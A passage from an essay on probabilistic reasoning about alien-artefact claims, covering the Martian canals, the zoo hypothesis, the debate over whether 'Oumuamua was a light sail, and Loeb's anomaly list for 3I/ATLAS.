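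Other philosophers think Sober's rule is too strict, because people often infer a maker without knowing what the maker wanted. They think the design argument is testable and fails because it conflicts with the evidence. Archaeologists do recognise some objects as artefacts without knowing what they were for, but they know a great deal about the makers, who were human.

A better reason to relax the rule is that a rough lower limit is sometimes enough. Kipping and Wright suggest that a long radio message full of information might be convincing. Suppose that only one civilisation in a million would send such a message, and that the chance of a natural source producing it is 1 in 10^30. The Bayes factor is then 10^24, and it would still be 10^15 if the guess about civilisations were a billion times too high. An error that large would determine the conclusion for a faint signal or an oddly shaped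 rock.

### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli saw a network of fine lines on Mars and called them *canali*. As The Public Domain Review explains, the Italian word covers natural channels as well as dug ones, while the English "canals" suggests digging. Other astronomers soon saw the lines too.

Percival Lowell, an American who built an observatory in Arizona to study Mars, argued that intelligent beings had made the lines. His main argument, according to American Heritage, was that the lines were too straight and regular to be natural. He also thought they were even in width and met at round spots, which he called oases. Each spring the lines seemed to darken from the pole towards the equator at about 51 miles a day, and then on into the other hemisphere. Lowell took the darkening for vegetation watered by melting polar snow. Water does not run from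 pole to equator by itself, so he concluded that someone was moving it. Because the network spanned the planet, he inferred that its builders had given up war. In 1906 he wrote that we may consider it certain that Mars is inhabited.

Lowell inferred nearly everything he believed about the Martians from the lines he was using them to explain. For example, he took the oases' round shape as a sign that the builders were intelligent, because a circle lets them reach the most land with the least travel. If the oases had been long and thin, he could have inferred that the builders kept their fields close to the water. His theory was still better than a bare appeal to aliens, because he gave the builders a purpose, irrigation, which implied that the lines should darken in a certain order.

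Lowell compared intelligent builders with natural processes on Mars as explanations for the lines, but he gave too little weight to the possibility that the lines were not on Mars at all. The Greenwich astronomer E. Walter Maunder had suggested in 1894 that the eye was combining details too small to see separately. He and J. E. Evans later tested this idea on schoolboys and reported the experiments in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars* (Evans and Maunder, 1903). They hung a disc about the size of a saucer in front of a class of about twenty boys, most of them aged 12 to 14, who knew nothing about how Mars looks through a telescope. The boys sat 15 to 62 feet away and had to copy what they saw into a printed circle, drawing only what they were sure of.

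The first disc had dark patches and six black dots but no lines. Of the six boys sitting about 35 feet away, five joined dots with fine straight lines, which matched canals on the maps of Mars. The fourteen boys who sat nearer or farther away drew none. For another disc, Evans and Maunder copied one of Schiaparelli's drawings without its canals and added small irregular marks and some winding, river-like ones. Between them, the 39 boys who copied it drew twelve canals that appear on the recognised charts. Three of them also drew the same short line, which does not seem to be on Schiaparelli's maps.

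The number of canals the boys drew depended on how far they were from the disc. Evans and Maunder moved some of the boys to new places and had them copy the same disc again. Including the repeat drawings by the sixteen boys who moved closer, the boys drew an average of 2 canals each from 15 feet away, 5 from about 25 feet and 1.3 from about 37 feet. The boys could see the marks as they were up close and could hardly see them from far away, but at the middle distance the marks ran together into lines. When the disc showed only the outlines of the dark regions, with no small marks, none of the 19 boys drew a canal, so they were not drawing lines out of habit.

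Evans and Maunder also showed eleven boys a disc with real lines on it, and ten of them (91 per cent) drew the lines. When there were no lines, the boys drew them 5 of 20 times (25 per cent) on the first disc, and 7 of 7 times on the Schiaparelli disc from about 23 feet. A drawing with canals in it therefore has a rough Bayes factor for real lines of 3.6 using the first disc and 0.9 using the Schiaparelli disc. These are small samples, and astronomers at telescopes may have performed differently from boys looking at paper discs. But training would not necessarily have helped astronomers, since the boys drew canals more readily with practice.

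Adding more observers would not have helped much either, because people may all join up the same small marks in the same way. The boys agreed with one another more closely about the canals than about the broad features that were really there. Astronomers naturally took the agreement between their own drawings as confirmation, but it was weak evidence for the same reason.

Evans and Maunder concluded that the lines did not exist. The copying experiments alone do not establish that, because they show only that the drawings were poor evidence. The paper also makes a better argument. The eye can detect a line much thinner than the smallest dot it can see, so if Mars had been covered with real lines, every observer would have seen them and there would have been no controversy. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi observed Mars with the largest telescope in Europe, at Meudon, and found that the hard geometric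 lines were an illusion, as JF Ptak Science Books recounts. Lowell never changed his mind. Spacecraft have since photographed the whole planet and found no canals.

### A claim built to evade tests

Lowell's Martians supposedly left marks that people could check, but the hidden extraterrestrials of the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973, leave none. If they hide perfectly, the probability that our searches find nothing is 1, the same as if no extraterrestrials exist. The Bayes factor between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, however many stars we search. In Kipping and Wright's terms, TPP is 0 by definition under the zoo hypothesis.

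The silence favours the zoo hypothesis over the claim that the Galaxy is full of civilisations that make no effort to hide, which is why the hypothesis appeals to people puzzled by the Fermi paradox. But it works only if they all hide, all the time. Suppose 100 groups in the Galaxy could contact us and each has a 95 per cent chance of staying hidden. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Defenders reply that the groups need not be independent, since one very old civilisation might force all the others to hide. That removes the 100 separate decisions but adds the assumption that somebody controls the Galaxy, has kept to one policy for millions of years, and can block every stray signal.

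Some astrobiologists think that within about fifty years we will be able to eliminate the ways in which extraterrestrials in the Galaxy could hide. That would test the hypothesis that they are hiding, but only if its defenders say now how well extraterrestrials can hide. Otherwise, defenders can always claim that extraterrestrials have a better way to hide.

### What a definite claim costs

A claim about aliens becomes testable when somebody says what the aliens built. The claim that an object passing through the Solar System is artificial implies nothing about how it should look or move. But if the object is a sail less than a millimetre thick, pushed by sunlight, it should accelerate away from the Sun without giving off gas, by an amount that astronomers can calculate from its thickness.

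If one artificial object in 1,000 is a sail of this kind, the prior for the sail is one in a billion. But the sail hypothesis is specific enough to give the observation a definite probability. Suppose the chance of measuring the right push without gas is 90 per cent for the sail and 1 in 10,000 for a natural body.

| | Artificial, nothing more said | Thin sail |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
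| Probability of the push without gas | at least 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Bayes factor against a natural body if astronomers find it | at least 9 | 9,000 |
| Odds if astronomers find it | at least 1 to 110,000 | 1 to 110,000 |
| Bayes factor if they do not find it | no definite value | 0.1 |

The sail hypothesis gains a Bayes factor of 9,000 over a natural body, but its prior is a thousand times lower than that of the broader claim that aliens built the object. For the broader claim, the probability of the observation is an average over everything aliens might have built, and sails are only a thousandth of that. They contribute 0.9 divided by 1,000, or 0.0009, which is nine times the figure for a natural body. Nobody knows how much the other 999 thousandths contribute. The penalty for being specific therefore applies either way, in the prior for the sail or in the probability of the observation for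 the broader claim.

If astronomers see gas, the odds that the object is a sail fall tenfold, but the odds that it is artificial in some way may hardly change.

The claim that a civilisation lives at a nearby star implies nothing about radio signals, but if we add that it runs a transmitter at a stated power, always on and aimed at Earth, an engineer can calculate how strong the signal should be. If a telescope would detect that signal 99 per cent of the time, one observation without it divides the odds that the civilisation and its transmitter both exist by 100. But if only one in 10,000 civilisations would run such a transmitter, the same observation lowers the odds that anyone lives there by only about one part in 10,000.

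The shares of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are still guesses about what aliens do, but they are now part of the prior, where readers can replace them with their own. The Bayes factor of 9,000 comes from the physics of sails and natural bodies. This reasoning holds only if the thickness was chosen before the measurement. Someone who chooses it afterwards to match the observed push could have matched a different push just as easily, so the share for a sail of exactly that thickness should be much smaller than 1 in 1,000.

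## Why ruling out the known explanations is not enough

The sail hypothesis for 'Oumuamua came after astronomers had measured a push that they could not easily explain. Loeb and a colleague calculated how thin an object must be for sunlight to push it that hard. Loeb later argued, mostly by elimination, that the object was probably artificial because every natural explanation has problems. Whether that follows depends on both how bad the natural explanations are and how likely each kind of object was before the measurement.

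### What astronomers measured

The Pan-STARRS1 telescope in Hawaii discovered 'Oumuamua on 19 October 2017, forty days after its closest approach to the Sun. It had entered the Solar System at about 26 kilometres per second. Other telescopes could follow it only until early January 2018. It never appeared as more than a point of light, so astronomers had to infer its size and shape.

Its brightness changed about tenfold as it turned, roughly every eight hours. The pattern did not quite repeat, so the object was tumbling rather than spinning steadily about one axis. A body whose brightness varies that much is probably either long and thin, like a cigar, or flat, like a pancake. *Discovery and Preliminary Characterization of a Third Interstellar Object* (2025) gives the pancake's proportions as 6:6:1.

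Nobody detected any gas or dust coming off the object. Deep images showed no tail, as *An Overview of Exocomets* (2025) summarises, and the infrared Spitzer Space Telescope found no carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide. Spitzer did not detect the object's heat either, so the object cannot have been more than about 200 metres across.

Yet gravity alone does not explain how 'Oumuamua moved. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, its extra acceleration was about 0.0005 centimetres per second squared, and this fell off roughly with the square of the distance. The extra acceleration was about 0.08 per cent of that due to the Sun's gravity, but thirty times the measurement uncertainty. *Revisiting the trajectory of the interstellar object 'Oumuamua* (2023) found that the data favour a push straight away from the Sun, which would fit either sunlight pressing on the object or gas escaping from its sunlit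 side.

Comets often move like this, because sunlight turns their ice to gas and the escaping gas gives the comet a slight push. But for ordinary cometary gas to push 'Oumuamua this much, the object would have had to lose about a tenth of its mass, according to Loeb, and the Spitzer Space Telescope should have detected the gas.

### A sheet less than a millimetre thick

Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, asked whether sunlight could have done the pushing. Light exerts a slight pressure on whatever it hits, and this pressure weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, as the push on 'Oumuamua did. The acceleration is

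a = C_R × L / (4πr²c) ÷ (m/A),

where L is the Sun's power output, r the distance from the Sun, c the speed of light, and m/A the object's mass divided by the area facing the Sun. C_R runs from 1 for a surface that absorbs all light to 2 for a perfect mirror. The measured acceleration requires an m/A of about 0.09 grams per square centimetre if the surface absorbs all light. For solids with a density of 1 to 3 grams per cubic centimetre, that means a sheet 0.9 to 0.3 millimetres thick. By their calculation, such a sheet could drift across much of the Galaxy before gas and dust slowed it down.

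Bialy and Loeb concluded that, if sunlight pushed 'Oumuamua, it belonged to an unknown class of thin objects, either natural or made by a civilisation. It might have been a discarded sail or, in a "more exotic" scenario, a working probe sent here on purpose. A probe aimed at us would also explain why Pan-STARRS found 'Oumuamua after searching so little of space. If such objects travel at random, each star must have thrown out about 10^15 of them on average, at least a hundred times more than theorists had predicted.

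The fitted thickness is not evidence for a sail. The inverse-square decline is better evidence, because a push from sunlight would weaken at that rate, but the data also fit somewhat different rates of decline. Loeb's best evidence that artificial objects behave this way is 2020 SO, another object that drifted away from the Sun without a tail, which Pan-STARRS found in September 2020. It turned out to be a rocket booster from a 1966 NASA mission, light for its size because its walls were thin.

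Tumbling is a serious problem for the sail, because a sheet a hundred metres wide and less than a millimetre thick nearly disappears when seen edge-on. *Observable tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) modelled a tumbling sail and found a chance below 1.5 per cent that its brightness would vary by the amount astronomers saw. The chance that it would have been bright enough to appear in all 55 follow-up observations was 0.4 per cent. Both figures reflect the same edge-on moments, so they should not be multiplied, but either one is bad for a flat sail. A disc with the 6:6:1 proportions would stay visible from every side. Two of the paper's four authors had earlier proposed that 'Oumuamua was a natural fragment of a body torn apart by its star, though that does not affect the geometry.

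Bialy and Loeb had allowed for other shapes, such as a curved sheet or a hollow cone, which might not vanish when seen edge-on. Switching to one of these shapes would add an assumption that nobody had a reason to make before the flat sail conflicted with the observations.

Curran (2021), in *'Oumuamua as a light sail*, argues that light sails would be a poor way to travel between stars because they cannot reach a considerable fraction of the speed of light. This counts more against 'Oumuamua being a working probe than against it being debris. At 26 kilometres per second, it would have taken about 50,000 years to arrive from even the nearest star.

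### The natural explanations and their faults

The least exotic proposal is that 'Oumuamua was a comet that gave off water vapour and very little else. No telescope searched for water vapour with enough sensitivity to detect it. The ISSI 'Oumuamua Team argued for this proposal in a 2019 review that judged the object natural. The limit on its carbon monoxide fits known comets, but its carbon dioxide would have to be about ten times below the usual range. The team suggested that repeated passes near its home star might have used up its carbon compounds, but there is no evidence of such passes.

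Darryl Seligman and Gregory Laughlin proposed frozen hydrogen, which evaporates so easily that sunlight would drive off plenty of gas, and Spitzer could not have detected that gas. The easy evaporation is also the proposal's main fault. Assuming a trip of about 170 million years from a distant gas cloud, Loeb and Thiem Hoang calculated that a hydrogen iceberg would evaporate on the way here unless it had started out implausibly large.

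Alan Jackson and Steven Desch proposed nitrogen ice, which covers much of Pluto's surface. A collision could have knocked a piece off a similar planet around another star. Spitzer could not have detected nitrogen either, and *The evolution of exocomets and their source populations* (2026) notes that the fragment's odd shape could be due to erosion, first by cosmic rays (fast particles from space) on its way here and then by sunlight. But because cosmic rays erode nitrogen ice quickly, the fragment should have come from a fairly young star, and Loeb argues that young stars could not have thrown out enough nitrogen to produce as many objects as the discovery implies. That number comes from a single detection, though, which is statistically compatible with a density about forty times lower.

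Moro-Martín (2019), in *Could 1I/'Oumuamua be an icy fractal aggregate?*, considered whether sunlight could have pushed an extremely porous clump of icy dust rather than a sheet. This would fit the formula, which requires only that the object be light for its area. A ball 100 metres in radius would need to be more than a hundred times less dense than air. Loeb doubts that anything so flimsy could hold together after the Sun had heated it to hundreds of degrees.

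In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Seligman suggested that the gas was hydrogen that cosmic rays had split from ordinary water ice during the long journey, and that it stayed trapped until sunlight warmed the ice and released it. This is probably the best of the natural proposals, since comets contain a lot of water ice and cosmic rays can reach much of the ice in a small body. Its weak point is the amount of gas. Hoang and Loeb replied that the escaping hydrogen would cool the ice and leave too little of it warm enough to produce the push. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) lists the proposal among several that can explain the acceleration, and reports a consensus that current knowledge does not justify claims of technology.

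Astronomers have also found more than a dozen small bodies in our Solar System that accelerate without a visible tail, and now call them dark comets. According to *Discovery and Preliminary Characterization of a Third Interstellar Object*, these bodies suggest that accelerations like 'Oumuamua's may be more common than people thought. They do not show which gas was responsible, but they are at least as relevant as the rocket booster 2020 SO, which showed that a thin artificial shell can move this way. Because the dark comets suggest that natural bodies can too, the Bayes factor of the acceleration for an artificial object is lower than it seemed in 2018.

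*When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) calls 'Oumuamua "unresolved and contested". The two interstellar objects found since, 2I/Borisov and 3I/ATLAS, look much more like ordinary comets, but that does not show that objects like 'Oumuamua are rare, because larger bodies that give off gas and dust are far brighter and easier for telescopes to find.

### What the case for an artefact needs

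In his book *Extraterrestrial* (2021), Loeb put the chance that a comet would have all of 'Oumuamua's oddities at "one-in-a-trillion, give or take". He also cited Sherlock Holmes's rule that, once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth.

The philosopher Christopher Cowie thinks Loeb is probably wrong but that Loeb's critics have often misunderstood his argument. In *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Cowie, 2022), he notes that the 2019 review showed only that natural explanations are possible, which Loeb had never denied. The review also listed the object's shape, rotation and origin as open questions. Loeb claimed that the natural explanations are improbable, and showing that they are possible does not refute that claim.

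Cowie divides the case for 'Oumuamua being an artefact into a negative claim, that natural explanations do badly, and a positive claim, that an artificial explanation does better. The positive claim has two parts, that a solar sail would behave roughly as 'Oumuamua did and that we had a fair chance of encountering one.

The second part is easy to overlook. Cowie's grandfather used to listen to church music in the house. If Cowie came home and heard church music, his grandfather's presence would explain it very well, but it is not a good explanation because his grandfather is long dead. For 'Oumuamua, nobody knows whether alien sails are common or do not exist. Cowie says only that the chance of meeting one is unknown, not that it is low, and he argues that this is enough to defeat Loeb's argument on either of two readings.

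On one reading, the argument is an inference to the best explanation: we compare the candidates and accept the best one. But if we do not know how good the artificial explanation is, we cannot say that it is better than the natural one. A defender of Loeb could reply that we cannot say it is worse either. Cowie agrees, but denies that this makes the two equally likely, because not knowing how good one explanation is does not make it as good as the other.

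On the other reading, the argument works by elimination, which seems to avoid the problem because it requires only that the rival explanations fail. Cowie imagines scientists who reject nine of ten possible explanations as deeply problematic and accept the tenth without examining it. If they had examined it, they might have found it worse than the other nine. Holmes's rule is safe when the alternatives are impossible, but Loeb has shown at most that they are improbable. Cowie therefore thinks we should not argue by elimination if, on a reasonable but pessimistic estimate, the remaining explanation is worse than those we have rejected.

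A reasonable estimate of the chance that an interstellar object is an alien artefact can be very low. Cowie supposes that a million planets in our Galaxy each sent out one craft like Voyager 2, the NASA probe now in interstellar space, and he thinks we would probably never meet one. If each of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars has thrown out 10^15 natural objects, as the discovery of 'Oumuamua seemed to imply, only one interstellar object in 10^20 would be such a craft. On the lowest theoretical forecast of natural objects, the figure would still be only one in a trillion.

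The sail may matter less than it seems to in Loeb's case that 'Oumuamua was artificial. In *The 'Oumuamua Controversy*, Cowie imagines a new analysis showing that the push on the object falls off with the cube of its distance from the Sun, not the square. That would rule out a sail, but Cowie thinks it would not weaken the case, and might even strengthen it. He concludes that the case depends mostly on optimism about meeting alien artefacts.

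However, our ignorance about alien sails does not by itself refute Loeb's argument. Suppose one interstellar object in a million is a sail, and one sail in a thousand would look like 'Oumuamua (both numbers are invented). If only one natural object in a trillion would look like it, the Bayes factor is a billion and the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a sail. So a sail could be the more likely explanation despite a very low prior, if Loeb's figure of one in a trillion applies to natural objects of every kind.

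### Explanations nobody has thought of

Loeb's figure applies to comets like those we know. Ruling out the known explanations does not rule out a natural one that nobody has thought of.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford drew attention to such unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had while failing to think of others that fitted the evidence equally well, some of which later scientists accepted. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. Peter Vickers, another philosopher, later applied the idea to the search for extraterrestrial life.

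An explanation nobody has thought of is more likely in some subjects than in others. Engineers know roughly what can make a bridge collapse, while physicists know that there is much they do not understand about fundamental physics. Cowie places small bodies from other stars somewhere between the two. Karen Meech, an astronomer who helped study 'Oumuamua, told him that nobody had seen such a flat or elongated object of this size, but that astronomers had almost never studied objects this small. The first clear views of Pan, a small moon of Saturn, also showed a bizarre shape that no theory explained, but researchers later reproduced it in simulations.

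Phosphine, which astronomers reported on Venus, is another example. In 2020 researchers proposed the gas as a sign of life with "no known abiotic false positives on terrestrial planets", but by 2024 others had described at least three ways lifeless chemistry might make it (Kipping, 2026, *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*).

Unconceived alternatives can completely change the result of the calculation for 'Oumuamua. Suppose that 1 in 100 natural interstellar objects is of a kind nobody has thought of, and that 1 in 1,000 of those would look like 'Oumuamua. The chance that a natural object would look like 'Oumuamua is then at least 1 in 100,000, instead of one in a trillion. The Bayes factor for a sail falls from a billion to 100, and the odds become 10,000 to 1 against a sail. Nearly all of the probability of a natural origin now comes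 from the unknown kinds, so further evidence against familiar comets would hardly change the odds.

Cowie considers the objection that this gives his side a "blank cheque". If people can always appeal to an unknown natural cause, it seems that nothing could ever count against a natural origin. He accepts that it is a blank cheque to some degree, but thinks it reasonable because people have often found natural explanations for things that once puzzled them, including things they could have attributed to aliens. The appeal also gets weaker as knowledge grows and leaves less room for unknown causes, so he advises anyone who hopes to find aliens to help astronomers learn more about natural processes. He adds that finding fossil microbes on Mars could make alien artefacts seem more likely.

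Loeb responded that better data, not philosophical arguments, will settle what 'Oumuamua was. He is probably right that only data could settle it, but people still have to decide what to believe in the meantime, and that requires estimating how likely an unknown natural cause is.

### Chariots and jets

Cowie also suggested that sails are more credible than Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star to collect its light. He reasoned that anyone able to build a Dyson sphere could probably build a sail, but not the other way round. Ćirković (2022), in *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity*, objects that old technologies do not always remain common. By Cowie's reasoning, an alien looking at the Earth today should expect more horse chariots than jet aircraft, since people who can build jets can also build chariots.

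Ćirković also argues that any aliens are likely to be much older than we are and may have given up sails long ago, because half of all Earth-like planets are more than about 6.4 billion years old, while the Earth is about 4.6 billion. He adds that a Dyson sphere would be visible from much of the Galaxy for perhaps millions of years, while a sail is visible only briefly, and only from the planetary system it visits.

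Ćirković also accuses Loeb and Cowie of coming close to the conjunction fallacy, which here would mean thinking it more probable that 'Oumuamua is an artefact and a solar sail than that it is an artefact. He informally asked about a dozen astrobiologists, and most of them apparently made this mistake.

Ćirković is right that being easier to build does not make something more common. But the comparison with chariots works less well for debris, because chariots rot, while a sheet drifting between the stars might outlast its makers by millions of years, so old sails could accumulate. In any case, Ćirković's points make a sail less likely but do not affect Cowie's two main arguments.

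### The 9 per cent limit

Kipping and Wright calculated how likely an unknown natural cause can be before it prevents anyone from claiming to have detected aliens. In their Experiment C, a positive result leaves two possible explanations, aliens or an unknown process. That process might be natural, or it might be an unrecognised human activity, such as a secret satellite.

Let s be the odds, after the data are in, that no known process is responsible. Let u be the chance that the cause is an unknown process rather than aliens, given that no known process is responsible. For every unit of probability that belongs to known processes, s units belong to the rest. Of these, us belong to unknown processes and (1 − u)s to aliens. The odds for aliens against everything else are therefore

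O = (1 − u)s / (us + 1).

In the best case, the data leave no doubt that all known processes fail. Then s is so large that the 1 in the denominator no longer matters, and

O = (1 − u) / u.

For the odds to be better than 10 to 1, u must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. For 100 to 1, it must be below 1/101. If s is only 100, the limit on u for odds of 10 to 1 falls to about 8 per cent. If s is 10 or less, the odds cannot be better than 10 to 1, whatever the value of u.

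Better evidence that the known processes fail increases s but does not lower u. To lower u, astronomers need data that would be more likely if aliens were responsible than if an unknown process were, such as a long, readable message. The formula assumes that they have no such data.

The value of u depends on both parts of Cowie's criticism. Let N be the chance that an interstellar object is of an unknown natural kind and looks like 'Oumuamua, and A the chance that it is artificial and looks like 'Oumuamua. Then u = N / (N + A), so u is below 1/11 only if A is more than ten times N. In the invented example above, A was 1 in a billion and N was 1 in 100,000, which makes u 99.99 per cent. With the same A, someone claiming odds of 10 to 1 for aliens would need an N below 1 in 10 billion. That would be a very confident claim about interstellar objects when astronomers had just seen the first one.

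Past cases do not lower u either. When astronomers first detected the regular radio pulses of a pulsar in 1967, they briefly considered aliens, but the source was a spinning neutron star. If nine such puzzles had all turned out to have natural causes, the chance that the next one did too would be 10/11 by Laplace's rule, ten times the limit.

### When the rate of false positives is unknown

One might hope that a survey of many targets would do better than a single odd object. Kipping examines this for an ideal instrument that never misses a signature and never makes an error of its own. Nobody knows f, the fraction of targets on which life produces the signature, or the rate of confounders, so he treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for both. After p positives among n targets, the Bayes factor for life being present in the sample, as opposed to f being 0, is

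1/(n − p + 1) + 1/(n − p + 2) + … + 1/(n + 1).

NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope, may study about 25 Earth-like planets. If all 25 tested positive, the Bayes factor would be only 3.9. Reaching 10, which Kipping counts as strong evidence, would take 12,366 targets, all testing positive. The number is so large because a confounder present almost everywhere would explain a run of positives just as well as life present almost everywhere. Two other ways of expressing ignorance about the rates raise the number to more than 40 trillion.

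The same calculation applies to technosignatures. If we treat 'Oumuamua as one positive among the three known interstellar objects, the Bayes factor is 1/3 + 1/4, or about 0.6. This is slight evidence against technology, because we would expect more positives if f could be anything between 0 and 1.

It would help to know that confounders have some maximum rate, but Kipping shows that the answer is very sensitive to the maximum.

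| Highest confounder rate allowed | Targets needed for strong evidence of life, if all test positive |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 14 |
| 99 per cent | 83 |
| 99.9 per cent | 461 |
| 99.99 per cent | 2,165 |
| 100 per cent | 12,366 |

It is hard to justify a maximum of 99.9 per cent over one of 99.99 per cent, yet the choice changes the number of targets almost fivefold.

Kipping suggests dividing the targets into two groups, chosen so that life should be more common in one than in the other but confounders should be equally common in both. If one group then has many more positives, confounders cannot easily explain the difference. Two groups of 12 targets have 169 possible results, 40 of which would be strong evidence for life, whereas no result from a single group of 24 would be. With 76 or more targets split into two groups, over half of the possible results would be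 strong evidence for life. These shares are not the chances of finding such evidence, because the results that would reveal life will seldom occur if life is rare.

Suppose that 12 of the 24 targets test positive. If all 24 targets are in one group, the Bayes factor for life is 0.7. If there are two groups and all 12 positives are in one of them, Kipping's formulas give a Bayes factor of about 33,000.

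The figure of 33,000 holds only if the confounder rate is exactly the same in both groups. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that each group has its own unrelated rate, the figure falls to about 8 by a rough calculation, which is no longer strong evidence. The fraction of targets with life must also differ between the groups, or dividing the targets into groups adds nothing.

Kipping admits that it is hard to meet both conditions at once. Planets that are too hot or too cold for liquid water probably have less life, but they also have different chemistry, and so perhaps different confounders. He tentatively suggests a comparison based on the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. It would compare Earth-mass planets that are alone in this zone with those that share it with another Earth-mass planet. If life can spread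 between neighbouring planets, it should be more common in the second group, and there is no obvious reason why confounders would be. But nobody knows how common such neighbours are, and there may be too few of them near enough to observe.

A similar comparison for interstellar objects would need far more than three of them. It would also need a group in which artificial objects should be more common. If someone is sending probes here, objects that pass close to the Earth would be one such group. But those objects are also the easiest to see with telescopes, and astronomers are most likely to notice something odd about them.

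## How counting oddities after the fact misleads

The ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object, on 1 July 2025, almost four months before it came closest to the Sun. Observers followed it well into 2026, which gave them time to notice many odd things about it. They measured its orbit, speed, brightness, colour, gases, dust and rotation. Loeb collected the measurements that seemed strange and gave probabilities for some of them.

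### Loeb's list

Within weeks of the discovery of 3I/ATLAS, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, listed nine considerations in favour of its being a spacecraft. They estimated a 0.2 per cent chance that a natural object's orbit would lie so close to the plane of the planets, and a 0.005 per cent chance that it would pass so near Venus, Mars and Jupiter. The Sun would also hide the object from Earth at its closest point to the Sun, the best moment for a spacecraft to brake, and they put the chance of that at 7 per cent. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and thought the object was by far most likely to be a natural comet.

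By October, Loeb had listed seven anomalies, which Freethought Blogs' *The illogical logic of Avi Loeb and the 3I/ATLAS clown show* (2025) reproduces. He used them to estimate a 30 to 40 per cent chance that the object was not fully natural.

| Anomaly | Loeb's probability | What later data showed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 km across, far heavier than the first two objects | none | Probably less than 1 km across |
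| A jet pointing towards the Sun | none | Real, and probably heavy dust |
| More nickel than iron, more carbon dioxide than water | none | Iron appeared as the comet warmed; the excess of carbon dioxide was real |
| Extreme polarisation of its light | none | Real, and similar to that of icy bodies beyond Neptune |
| Orbit within 5 degrees of the planets' plane | 0.2 per cent | Unchanged |
| Passes near Mars, Venus and Jupiter | 0.005 per cent | Unchanged |
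| Came from within 9 degrees of the "Wow! Signal", an unexplained radio burst of 1977 | 0.6 per cent | Unchanged |

Loeb's list of anomalies grew from eight on 29 October to 15, according to IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Shock*, and IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* counts 18. IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS* reports one addition, that the sunward jet lay within eight degrees of the object's rotation axis, which he gave a 0.5 per cent chance. Another, in a ranking published by New Space Economy, was that the object would pass Jupiter at a distance almost exactly equal to the radius of the planet's Hill sphere, the region where Jupiter's gravity can hold a moon against the pull of the Sun. The ranking gives that a probability of 0.004 per cent.

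According to Gulf News' *7 anomalies of the 3I/ATLAS comet*, Loeb mainly argues that each anomaly has a possible natural explanation but that all seven together strain the usual models. Several independent pieces of weak evidence can indeed add up to strong evidence. Loeb also worries about experts seeing only what they expect. In *The Anti-Tail of 3I/ATLAS Wobbled Before Perihelion* (Loeb, 2025), he published a letter from the philosopher Nir Eisikovits about Pearl Harbor, where American radar operators detected the Japanese planes but took them for bombers due from California.

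The Pearl Harbor example is a good argument for taking a second look. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, which Loeb wrote with Konrad Szocik, likewise treats oddities as a reason to observe an object while it is still within reach, and warns against reading them as a probability that the object is artificial. The figure of 30 to 40 per cent depends on the numbers in the list, but the case for observing 3I/ATLAS does not.

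### What 3I/ATLAS turned out to be

3I/ATLAS was a comet, as most astronomers had thought from the first days. Several telescopes saw a faint haze around it on 2 July. Hibberd and colleagues suggested that the haze might only be blurring from the object's motion, but *Is Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Tech?* (2025) reported that same month that sharper pictures from the Gemini North telescope and then Hubble showed an ordinary-looking comet. NASA's TESS satellite had happened to record the object in May, when it was already active at more than six times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

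In August, telescopes detected the missing gas, including plenty of carbon dioxide and smaller amounts of water, carbon monoxide, cyanide and nickel vapour. Finding none in July had not been odd, because comets rarely give off detectable gas so far from the Sun.

The size anomaly disappeared too. In August, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) still used a diameter of about 20 kilometres in *The Loeb Scale*, and argued that astronomers should have found a million smaller objects before one that large. But that estimate assumed that all the light came from a solid surface, when most of it came from the surrounding dust. Hubble's images put the nucleus at no more than 5.6 kilometres across. Loeb then calculated a minimum of 5 kilometres, reasoning that the object must be heavy because escaping gas had not yet measurably pushed it. After it passed the Sun, astronomers did measure a push, and estimated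 from it that the nucleus was between about 0.5 and 0.75 kilometres across.

The nickel has a chemical explanation. Nickel and iron can each bind to carbon monoxide to form compounds that evaporate at low temperatures. The nickel compound evaporates first, so iron appeared only as the comet warmed, and the ratio of nickel to iron fell rapidly. Loeb had compared the ratio to that of industrial alloys, but an alloy's composition would not change as the comet approached the Sun.

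The sunward jet is probably made of relatively heavy dust grains that sunlight does not push back into the tail, according to Nick James's *Reply To* on the British Astronomical Association's forum. Loeb himself reported that the jet wobbled every 7.74 hours. This would fit a single active spot near one pole of a nucleus that rotates about every 15.5 hours. Other astronomers had derived a similar period, 16.2 hours, from changes in its brightness.

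Some of the oddities were real and interesting, but they are clues about where comets form. The comet's isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses) suggest that it formed somewhere very cold, and it may be about 12 billion years old, according to IBTimes UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026).

Hibberd and colleagues had made one dated prediction, that a craft or a probe from it would best reach Earth between 21 November and 5 December 2025, but nothing came. The comet passed Jupiter in March 2026 and is leaving the Solar System, and radio searches with the Green Bank and FAST telescopes found no credible signal. According to *What Happened to Comet 3I/Atlas* (2026), Loeb conceded that the comet was "most likely natural" but continued to stress its anomalies.

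### Fifty chances to look strange

The coincidences involving the orbit, the planets and the Wow! Signal remain on the list because no later measurement could explain them away. They need no explanation if such coincidences are common, which depends on how many Loeb could have chosen from.

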